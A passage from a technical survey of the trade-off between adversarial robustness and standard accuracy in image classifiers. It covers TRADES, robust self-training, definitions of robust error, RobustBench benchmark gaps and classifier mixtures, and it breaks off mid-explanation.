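| TRADES, highest weight on robustness | 98.9% / 84.5% | 91.2% / 48.6% | 13 |

The robust methods produced much smoother networks that fitted the training images almost perfectly, even under adversarial perturbation, but generalized poorly. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50 points lower on new images than on training images, and standard accuracy was 16 points lower. With ordinary training, standard accuracy fell by only 6 points.

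Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. On SVHN, with dropout, one version of TRADES went from 91.9% to 94.1% in standard accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% in robust accuracy, and its standard generalisation gap shrank from 7.5 points to 0.5. Its standard accuracy was still below the 96.7% of the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was smaller and less consistent, as dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by a few points but slightly lowered that of adversarial training. So part of the trade-off on these datasets comes from the training, although dropout did not remove all of it.

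In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how robust training can hurt accuracy even when the targets contain no noise and the best predictor is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They studied linear regression, where the learner predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Their setting has more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples, and the learner chooses the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

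A version of their three-feature example shows the mechanism. Let the target always be x₁ + x₃, so the best weights are (1, 0, 1). The model is trained on one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1, and the smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Robust training adds a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), also with target 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The added example is correct and moves the first weight towards its right value, but it also gives weight to the irrelevant second feature.

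Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in new inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10. The original weights are wrong by x₁, which gives a mean squared error of 1. The new weights are wrong by (x₁ − x₂)/2, which gives (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. Training on a correct perturbation therefore nearly triples the standard error.

In general, let v be the change that the extra examples make to the weights, w the difference that remains between the new weights and the best ones, and Σ the matrix of the features' variances and covariances. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that

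$$\text{standard error before}-\text{standard error after}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v.$$

The first term is the benefit of the extra examples and is never negative. The second is the damage in directions that the examples do not constrain, and it can be negative. In the example the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, for a net loss of 1.75. The damage disappears if the training data fix every weight, or if all features vary equally and independently, because then the learner's bias toward small weights matches what the error measures.

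Robust self-training, a method from earlier work, repairs this with unlabelled inputs. It has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Let that model label a large set of unlabelled inputs, then train a robust model on the labelled and the newly labelled inputs together.

The second model has to be robust and stay close to the ordinary model's predictions on realistic inputs. The unlabelled inputs show which features vary a lot, so the model avoids errors in the weights on those features, where they would raise the mean squared error most. In the example, the robustness constraint requires the first two weights to add to 1. Among the weights that satisfy it, robust self-training picks (10/11, 1/11, 1), which give a mean squared error of 1/11, or about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the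 method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its standard error.

For neural networks no such guarantee exists, but the method still helps. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is about 0.031:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
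|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

A fair comparison uses the same images for standard and adversarial training. On that basis, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without unlabelled images and by 4.6 points with them. Under the linear theory, the unlabelled images should eliminate this drop, not just reduce it.

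Robustness to some changes does not reduce accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained models to withstand rotations and shifts of the image instead of small pixel changes. This raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%.

### How much data would be enough?

If adversarial training lowers accuracy because data are scarce, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues appears to contradict this. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that with few examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, especially on MNIST. The advantage disappeared as they added examples, and on the full datasets the robust networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. Their explanation is that perturbed copies serve as useful extra examples when data are scarce, but once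 there are enough data to learn fragile, informative features, a robust network is less accurate because it can't use them.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the reverse trend on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the labelled set grew. They suggest that the gap might disappear with infinite data.

Both trends can be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Yifei Min and others proved in parallel work that with weak attacks, the gap first grows and then shrinks as data is added, and vanishes with infinite data. With attacks strong enough to change the true target, the gap remains no matter how much data there is. The experiments can't show which case applies to photographs, because every dataset is finite.

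Robustness may also require more data than it is possible to collect. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a family of tasks where a perfect robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is trivial, but robust learning is nearly impossible. Each input has a number of large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary table assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label. An ordinary classifier can therefore use the tiny feature alone and always be right. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to know the table, and it can learn an entry only by seeing that combination in training.

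With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the proof uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a robust classifier can only guess, so its robust accuracy, averaged over the possible tables, is at most 50.6%. Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies because the classes are at least 2 apart, so a robust nearest-class classifier exists. But building it requires knowing the label of nearly every combination in advance, so class separation doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned from a realistic amount of data.

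Prach and Lampert then looked for signs of this in real images. The 2025 version of their paper comes closest to testing the explanations against each other, because it varies data, computation and architecture separately. The main measure is certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14:

- Doubling the amount of CIFAR-10 training data added about 5 percentage points, with the amount of computation held constant.
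- Extra computation without extra data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.
- A convolutional network, a type designed for images, did about as well as a plain network after long training.
- Their robust networks could fit the training set almost perfectly, even at a radius of 1.
- A single architecture reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss function.

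These results are evidence against the idea that robust networks are simply too small or too constrained, because a network that fits 50,000 images robustly has enough capacity for those images. The idea does have some theoretical support. Morris and colleagues describe Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that robustness requires more complex classifiers, and a task by Nakkiran on which linear classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful once much more data is available.

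At 5 points per doubling, going from 61.7% to 93.2% would take more than six doublings, or roughly four million images. This estimate is optimistic, because on MNIST the curve flattens as it nears 100%.

Prach and Lampert also separated the directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary a lot from those along which they vary little. When they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the total variation remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on it. The 16 directions with the most variation contain 72% of the total, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43%. When they combined those 16 directions with the low-variation ones and left out everything between, an ordinary network reached 86% and a robust one 35%.

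This resembles their constructed task, where large features are hard to learn from and tiny ones are easy. But it also resembles the task with strong and weak features, where no amount of data helps. The two explanations differ on whether the large features would determine the label given enough examples. As evidence that they would, Prach and Lampert point to people, who recognise photographs accurately and aren't misled by small changes. That argument is weaker on benchmarks where networks outperform people.

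### Which answer counts as correct?

The usual definition of robust error and the exact-in-the-ball definition differ in one term. With 𝒪 for the true label, a classifier f fails on an input x if some change Δ within the radius gives

$$\underbrace{f(x+\Delta)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)}_{\text{usual definition}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{f(x+\Delta)\ne\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)}_{\text{exact definition}}.$$

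The two agree whenever no change within the radius alters the true label. They disagree completely on Zhang and colleagues' alternating strips of width ε. Other definitions give still other results:

| What the answer on the changed input has to match | Error of the Bayes classifier | Error of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| True label of the original input (usual definition) | 1 | 1/2 |
| The classifier's own answer on the original input | 1 | 0 |
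| True label of the changed input (exact definition) | 0 | 1 |
| True label, counting only changes that preserve it | 0 | 0 |

Under the exact definition, the Bayes classifier's error falls from 1 to 0 because it labels every point correctly, including the perturbed ones. The constant classifier goes from the lowest possible error to the highest because an attacker can move any point into a strip where the constant label is wrong. The conflict between accuracy and robustness on this task came entirely from the definition. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* warns that researchers often confuse such definitions, and that some apparent contradictions in the literature disappear when the definitions are distinguished.

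Suggala and colleagues propose the definition in the last row of the table. They count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after, and the classifier under test is right before and wrong after. They then minimise standard error plus a multiple of this adversarial error. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, any classifier that minimises this sum is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the multiple, so there is no trade-off. They also prove that the usual definition creates no trade-off if the Bayes classifier's answer is constant within ε of almost every input, as in their example with two squares. Without that margin, putting enough weight on robustness always reduces accuracy.

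However, their definition ignores every change that alters the true label, so the constant answer has an adversarial error of 0 on the strips, and its only penalty is the standard error of 1/2 in the sum. A network that is accurate on ordinary inputs but ignores meaningful changes near them would score well on both terms. The exact definition penalises that failure, so it is the only one in the table that covers both sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples.

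The exact definition needs true labels outside the dataset, and Gourdeau and colleagues show with a small example why ordinary data cannot supply them. Suppose every input is a string of bits whose first two bits are always equal. One possible labelling rule copies the first bit and another copies the second. The rules agree on all the data, so no number of examples can reveal which is right, but they disagree if an attacker flips one of the two bits. Whatever a learner chooses, its exact risk averaged over the two rules is at least 1/2.

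They extended this to a general theorem that if an attacker can flip even one bit, no class of rules beyond the most trivial is efficiently learnable under every data distribution. Learning can become possible if the learner can ask for the true label of any input, or if the distribution is smooth enough that neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, tried to turn the exact definition into a training method that uses probabilities for each label instead of single answers. Under the usual robust loss, a network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere is generally not optimal, because the loss favors outputting the same probabilities throughout the ball. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's output at each changed input with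 the true probabilities at that same input, so the true probabilities are optimal.

Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change from one image to the next, and their attempts to estimate this were too noisy. Instead they derived bounds. Let D be a distance between two sets of probabilities, and let C be the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. By the triangle inequality,

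$$|\text{usual robust error}-C|\;\le\;\text{SCORE}\;\le\;\text{usual robust error}+C,$$

where both errors use D as their measure. The upper bound means that reducing the usual error also tends to reduce SCORE at first. The lower bound means that this can go too far: once the usual error drops below C, reducing it further pushes up the lower limit on SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with C ≈ 0.12, SCORE began to rise at about the point where the usual error passed 0.12. The network had become smoother than the truth.

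In practice, Pang and colleagues replaced the standard measure of difference between probabilities with squared error and still trained on the original labels. With the help of a million generated images, their networks reached the top ranks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench uses the usual definition of robust accuracy, so the result shows that their loss function works well, but not whether a network follows the true label when it changes.

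Another option still requires the classifier's answer to stay constant around each example, but varies the radius. Chowdhury and Urner give each training example its own ball, with a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. They proved that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow when it is trained on points from these balls, provided the labels are not random. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines a related target, a classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes classifier and robust within regions that adapt to the data. Both approaches avoid the conflict by requiring less robustness where the classes are close, so an attacker who can make changes up to a fixed size may still succeed there.

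### Which explanation fits which task?

A new definition resolves the conflict on the alternating strips, but for the task with strong and weak features the answer depends on how the true label is defined. The attack shifts the weak features until they look like those of the other class. If the true label is the Bayes classifier's prediction for the altered input, the shift usually changes that label, and a model that changes its answer is correct. If the true label stays what it was before the attack, the new answer is wrong and the trade-off is real. The second definition suits an invisibly altered photograph of a cat, since it still shows a cat.

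Suggala and colleagues defend the first reading by arguing that people supply the labels, so they can be treated as the Bayes classifier. But they concede that if the reference classifier is not a Bayes classifier, minimising one error conflicts with minimising the other, and the trade-off returns. This would happen if photographs contain informative features that people ignore.

The tasks therefore respond differently to the two most obvious remedies:

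| Task | Would unlimited data remove the conflict? | Would the exact definition remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | No | Only if the attack changes the true label |
| Alternating strips | No | Yes |
| Noiseless linear regression | Yes | No, the attack already preserves the target |
| Prach and Lampert's table of labels | Yes, but the amount needed grows exponentially | Only if the attack changes the true label |

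For CIFAR-10, the answer depends on the radius. At the usual radius of 0.031, people can hardly see the changes, so the two definitions of robust error should nearly always agree, and a new definition can't explain the lost accuracy. The results with dropout, unlabelled images and larger training sets show that training and limited data explain part of the loss. It is still unclear whether they explain all of it, because every robust network in these experiments remained less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary one trained on the same images.

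At larger radii, the definition becomes the most likely source of the trade-off. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Mahmood Sharif and others suggesting that ℓ∞ changes above about 0.1 can alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 image. That is close to half the measured class separation of 0.212. On MNIST, the label people give an image can change at distances well below the measured separation, so the definition may require wrong answers even at a radius that looks safe by that measure.

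## How much accuracy do robust networks lose, and what reduces the loss?

On CIFAR-10, robust networks are on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of a similar design. The average comes from *VanillaBench*, which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The best recent models lose less accuracy, mainly because researchers train them on millions of computer-generated images.

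### The measured gap

The 186 models come from the RobustBench leaderboard, which has separate tracks for different datasets, norms and radii. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the ImageNet track uses larger photographs. For each robust model, *VanillaBench* subtracts the standard accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust one:

| Track | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to a similar ordinary design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
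|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −17.88 |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and an ordinary model of similar design estimates the loss from robust training, because the networks are roughly the same. The gap to the best ordinary model is the accuracy a user gives up by deploying a robust model instead of the most accurate one available. This gap is larger partly because record-holding models have other advantages, such as newer designs and training on huge outside image collections. On CIFAR-100, the record is 96.08%, while the median reference among similar designs is 80.75%. About 12 of the 29 points in the gap to the record are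 unrelated to robustness.

*VanillaBench* took the best ordinary models from the leaderboards of the website Papers with Code, and ordinary models similar in design to the robust ones from software libraries and the papers that introduced the designs. Two robust models had no match. For 94 of the other 184, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design, so *VanillaBench* used that of a related design. For example, it used the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16, a design common among the top robust models. The two numbers give the network's depth and width, and the number of weights grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so WideResNet-40-8 has about a seventh as many weights.

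With exact matches only, the mean gaps are −7.92, −4.04, −13.96 and −8.52 points, in the order of the table. The approximation therefore matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match. Even with an exact match, the gap depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% on CIFAR-10, but the one that RobustBench lists scores 94.78%, and using that figure would shrink the gap by more than a point.

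The averages also cover models from 2018 to 2024, and the later ones are more accurate. On ImageNet, the mean standard accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track are 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, about half the average gap. On CIFAR-100, the top ten are still 21.21 points below it.

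No newer model seems to have surpassed them. In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard had no entries from after 2024, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same 2024 model first.

These rankings depend on strong attacks. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, some of which use the network's internal gradients and some only its outputs. A new defence may resist AutoAttack but few other attacks, so *RobustBench*, the paper that presents the leaderboard, also invites adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence. A model called MeanSparse had the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 track, 75.28% under AutoAttack, until an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10% and the model fell to second place. Four published defences near the bottom of the table have robust accuracies below 2%.

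### TRADES

Write f(x) for the probabilities that a network assigns to the labels of image x. TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' adjustable training method, looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{L\big(f(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{correct label}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\Delta)\big)}_{\text{agreement}}\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the largest disagreement between the network's outputs on the original and altered images that any change within the radius can cause. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how heavily this disagreement is penalized.

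Each training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to every image in the batch. Without noise the two outputs would be identical, and the gradient would be zero and give the attack no direction.
2. Use ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image to increase the disagreement.
3. Compute both terms and adjust the network's weights to reduce their sum.

The agreement term in TRADES compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images, whereas adversarial training compares the output on the altered image with the label. Because the agreement term contains no label, it can also use unlabelled images, but a network that gives the same output for every image would satisfy it perfectly. On the alternating strips, TRADES approaches the Bayes classifier as β, the weight on the agreement term, goes to zero, and the constant classifier as β grows.

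The value of β can change which network training favours. Suppose network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one, with the rest on a single wrong label, while network B gives it 0.7 on both. The loss on the correct label is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for A and −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 for B. The disagreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal, is about 0.23 for A and zero for B. With β = 1, A has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36. With β = 6, A's total is 1.46 and B's is still 0.36, so training favours B, the less confident but steadier network.

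Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting curve on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and a radius of 0.031:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more than six points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds less than half a point. The tradeoff was much milder on MNIST with ε = 0.1, where raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

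The attack in these tests was weaker than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably somewhat lower. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10 with β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported a standard accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, which RobustBench later revised down to 53.08%. Their ordinary network of the same design had a standard accuracy of 95.29%, so the robust network lost more than ten points of standard accuracy. Adversarial training is also typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

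### More images and larger networks

Adjusting β moves a model along the curve, whereas more training images can raise both accuracies. The images can come from outside the dataset or from an image generator that has learned from the dataset itself. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables of RobustBench include several versions of WideResNet-70-16 that differ in their training images (standard accuracy first, then robust accuracy):

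| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own 50,000 | 85.29% / 57.14% | 60.86% / 30.03% |
| plus 1 million generated images | 88.54% / 64.20% | 63.56% / 34.64% |
| plus images from outside the dataset | 91.10% / 65.87% | 69.15% / 36.88% |
| plus 50 million generated images | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% |

The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same paper. Outside images raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. The other rows come from later papers that also changed the training recipe, which may explain some of their gains.

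The quality of the generated images appears to matter, as well as the number. A 2021 CIFAR-10 entry used the same network with 100 million generated images and reached 88.74% accuracy on clean images and 66.10% under attack, barely better than the entry with 1 million. The 2023 entry with 50 million images used newer generators and did far better on both measures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore includes image quality, along with network size and the amount of data, in the curves it fits to predict robustness. It uses three generators and enough images that the network sees each one only once.

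That study produced the first-place model, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, which has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The WideResNet-70-16 was smaller and trained on 50 million generated images, and its standard accuracy was 0.4 points lower and its robust accuracy 3.0 points lower. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacking 5 million images in total, so even a single pass over the 300 million generated images requires 60 times as many attacks.

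The effect of network size is easiest to see in four CIFAR-10 entries from one 2021 paper, all with 1 million generated images:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

Standard and robust accuracy both rose with network size at first, but the fourth network, which has about 50% more weights than the third, gained only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and no standard accuracy. More and better training images helped more than size. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images reached 92.44% standard and 67.31% robust accuracy, beating the largest network in the table with only about a tenth as many weights. The ten highest-ranked models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track all use at least 20 million generated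 images.

This fits earlier evidence, such as Raghunathan and colleagues' results with robust self-training, that part of the loss comes from too little data. But the comparison with ordinary networks is no longer quite fair, because those networks usually weren't trained on the generated images. If the images would help an ordinary network too, the published gaps understate how much accuracy a network loses by being made robust.

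### Combining two classifiers

Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one gets around the problem that a single network must do both jobs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities:

$$\text{mixed}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le 1,$$

where g is the ordinary network, h is the robust one and α is the robust network's share. This works because of a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. An ordinary network under attack is often wrong with a confidence close to 100%, so its confidence is no guide. Bai and colleagues discard it and let the ordinary network cast its whole vote for one label.

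It follows that the robust network overrules the ordinary one only if

$$h_{\text{own choice}}(x)-h_{\text{ordinary network's choice}}(x)>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.43. If the ordinary network correctly labels an unaltered photograph of a cat, while the robust network gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.35, the difference of 0.10 is below the threshold and the mixture outputs "cat". If an attacker then makes the ordinary network output "truck", while the robust network gives "cat" 0.75 and "truck" 0.10, the difference of 0.65 is above the threshold and the mixture still outputs "cat". If α were below 1/2, the threshold would exceed 1 and the robust network could never change the mixture's output, so an attacker would only need to fool the ordinary network.

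MixedNUTS adds a transformation that increases how much more confident the robust network is when it is right than when it is wrong, without changing its predicted label. Bai and colleagues choose the transformation's three parameters to maximise standard accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set level. Neither network needs retraining. Adaptive Smoothing, an earlier method by the same group, trains a third network to control the mixing.

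| Classifier | CIFAR-10, standard / robust | CIFAR-100, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 alone, 50 million generated images | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| Adaptive Smoothing | 95.23% / 68.06% | 85.21% / 38.72% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains almost eight points of standard accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gains about two points and loses about one. The larger gain on CIFAR-100 makes sense because ordinary networks exceed robust ones in standard accuracy by more there, so including one in the mixture can help more. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS reached 81.48% standard accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy.

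Because one network's output is all-or-nothing, the mixture has no useful gradient in places, so an ordinary attack can fail even when the mixture is not robust. Bai and colleagues therefore designed adaptive attacks that work around the missing gradients. These attacks lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 70.08% to 69.71%, so most of the robustness appears to be real.

The main drawback is that every image has to pass through both networks. The CIFAR-10 version of MixedNUTS has 499.5 million weights in total, and training its robust network still takes a lot of computation. In return, the user can shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training.

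These mixtures come closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. *VanillaBench* reports the smallest gap, −4.27 points, for MixedNUTS, but that figure corresponds to Adaptive Smoothing's accuracy of 95.23%. The gap for MixedNUTS is −4.31 points.

### Training methods from 2026

Some recent methods are designed to improve both clean and robust accuracy without extra images or a second network. The gains are small and depend on the attack used for testing.

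*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* observes that robust networks memorise difficult training images. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest images of CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of about 0% on them, while a network trained with them could reach 100%, so the second network had learned those images individually. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from training raised robust accuracy on the test set from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

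The proposed remedy keeps the hard images and softens their labels. Instead of demanding a probability of 100% for "cat", the training asks for somewhat less and spreads the remainder over the other labels. The more often the network misclassified an image earlier in training, the softer its label becomes. This adds little computation, since the network already produces the required answers during training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* gives these results under a strong adaptive version of AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255:

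| Dataset and training method | Original labels, standard / robust | Softened labels, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.19% / 51.80% | 87.13% / 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.66% / 54.08% | 85.36% / 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 62.88% / 27.36% | 62.95% / 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.78% / 28.05% | 63.32% / 29.68% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 92.96% / 35.20% | 92.94% / 42.01% |
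| SVHN, TRADES | 91.84% / 47.46% | 92.33% / 49.05% |

The method reliably improves robustness with little loss of standard accuracy, but it clearly improves both in only one case. Robust accuracy rose in every row. Standard accuracy rose by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 with TRADES and changed by half a point or less in the other rows. On a further dataset, STL-10, standard accuracy fell by about 0.8 points with either training method.

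The SVHN results also show that testing with a weak attack can exaggerate gains in robustness. Against plain projected gradient descent, softened labels appeared to raise the robust accuracy of adversarial training by almost 24 points, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but the gain was 7 points against the stronger attack.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, change only a few of the weights in an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet. They run one pass of adversarial training to measure the weights' gradients, then train only the 5% of candidate weights with the largest gradients. They hope that leaving the other weights unchanged will preserve more of the network's original accuracy.

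This does not happen consistently under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the transformer ViT-B reached 85.04% standard and 41.16% robust accuracy when adversarial training could change every weight, and 82.55% and 41.61% when it could change only the selected ones. With the TRADES loss, selective training gave 0.8 points more standard accuracy and 0.3 points less robust accuracy than full training. For two other transformers, selective adversarial training was worse than full training on both measures. ViT-B had a standard accuracy of 96.26% before any robust training, so every robustly trained version lost at least nine points.

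The method's practical benefit is lower peak memory use, which fell from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes while training time stayed the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method does not eliminate the trade-off.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher standard and robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, in tests that include AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a method that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. The method improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack but modestly lowers standard accuracy, which the paper describes as a common trade-off.

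### What remains of the gap

On CIFAR-10, the standard accuracy of the best single robust network is now 5.8 points below the record of 99.50%, and that of MixedNUTS is 4.3 points below. The loss can be smaller when a robust network is compared with an ordinary network of the same design. The WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% standard accuracy is between 2.3 and 3.6 points below its ordinary counterpart, depending on whose figure one uses. On CIFAR-100, the best single robust network is still about 21 points below the record, and MixedNUTS is 13 points below.

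Robust networks fall further short on robustness than on accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.3% of the unaltered test images (natural error), and attacks change its answer on another 20% (boundary error). MixedNUTS lowers natural error to 4.8% but raises boundary error to 25.5%, so the mixture helps most where attacks are rare.

It is unclear how much of that 20% any classifier could recover. Zhang and Sun estimated that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 67.49%, even at a smaller radius than the leaderboard's, yet the best network is 73.71% accurate under the strongest known attacks. Either those attacks miss harmful changes on at least 6% of the images, or the estimate is too low. Some of the remaining failures may also be on images whose true label is no longer clear, since people also misread some of the attacked images in the study behind the top model.

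## How can an ordinary network keep its answer when the right answer changes?

A network can ignore changes that alter the true label even if it wasn't trained to be robust. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images, so once one feature is enough to produce those answers, training does little to make the network use others. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed an extreme case of this by building images that look like one thing but get exactly the scores the network gives to an image of another.

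### Images with identical scores

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a network computes for an input x. The pre-image of those scores is the set of all inputs that produce the same list:

$$\{x^* : F(x^*)=F(x)\}.$$

Jacobsen and colleagues also define a larger pre-image, which contains every input with the same predicted label, and smaller ones, which contain the inputs that produce the same activations at some earlier layer. Two images with the same scores get the same label with the same confidence, so a safety check that uses only the scores can't distinguish them.

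A network that turns 784 pixels into ten scores inevitably has large pre-images, which are sets of images that produce the same scores. An image can typically vary in 774 dimensions without changing its scores. Much of this invariance is desirable, since a digit classifier should ignore the slant and thickness of the strokes. The invariance is excessive when images with different true labels share a pre-image.

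Under the unbounded definition, any such image is an invariance-based adversarial example, however little it resembles the original. Tramèr and colleagues added a bound that excludes most pairs of photographs of different objects. Their objection that an unbounded attack is trivial holds if only the label has to match, but requiring identical scores is a much stronger condition.

### Running a network backwards

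Most networks discard information at each layer, which makes it impossible to recover the input from the output. An invertible network keeps as many numbers as it receives. An invertible layer can split its input into two halves, a and b, and output a + g(b) and b, where g can be any function, including a small neural network. Subtracting g(b) from the first half of the output recovers a exactly. The next layer changes the second half and leaves the first unchanged.

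Jacobsen and colleagues used a network whose final output divides into class scores and unused variables. Only the scores affect the label. To combine two images, A and B:

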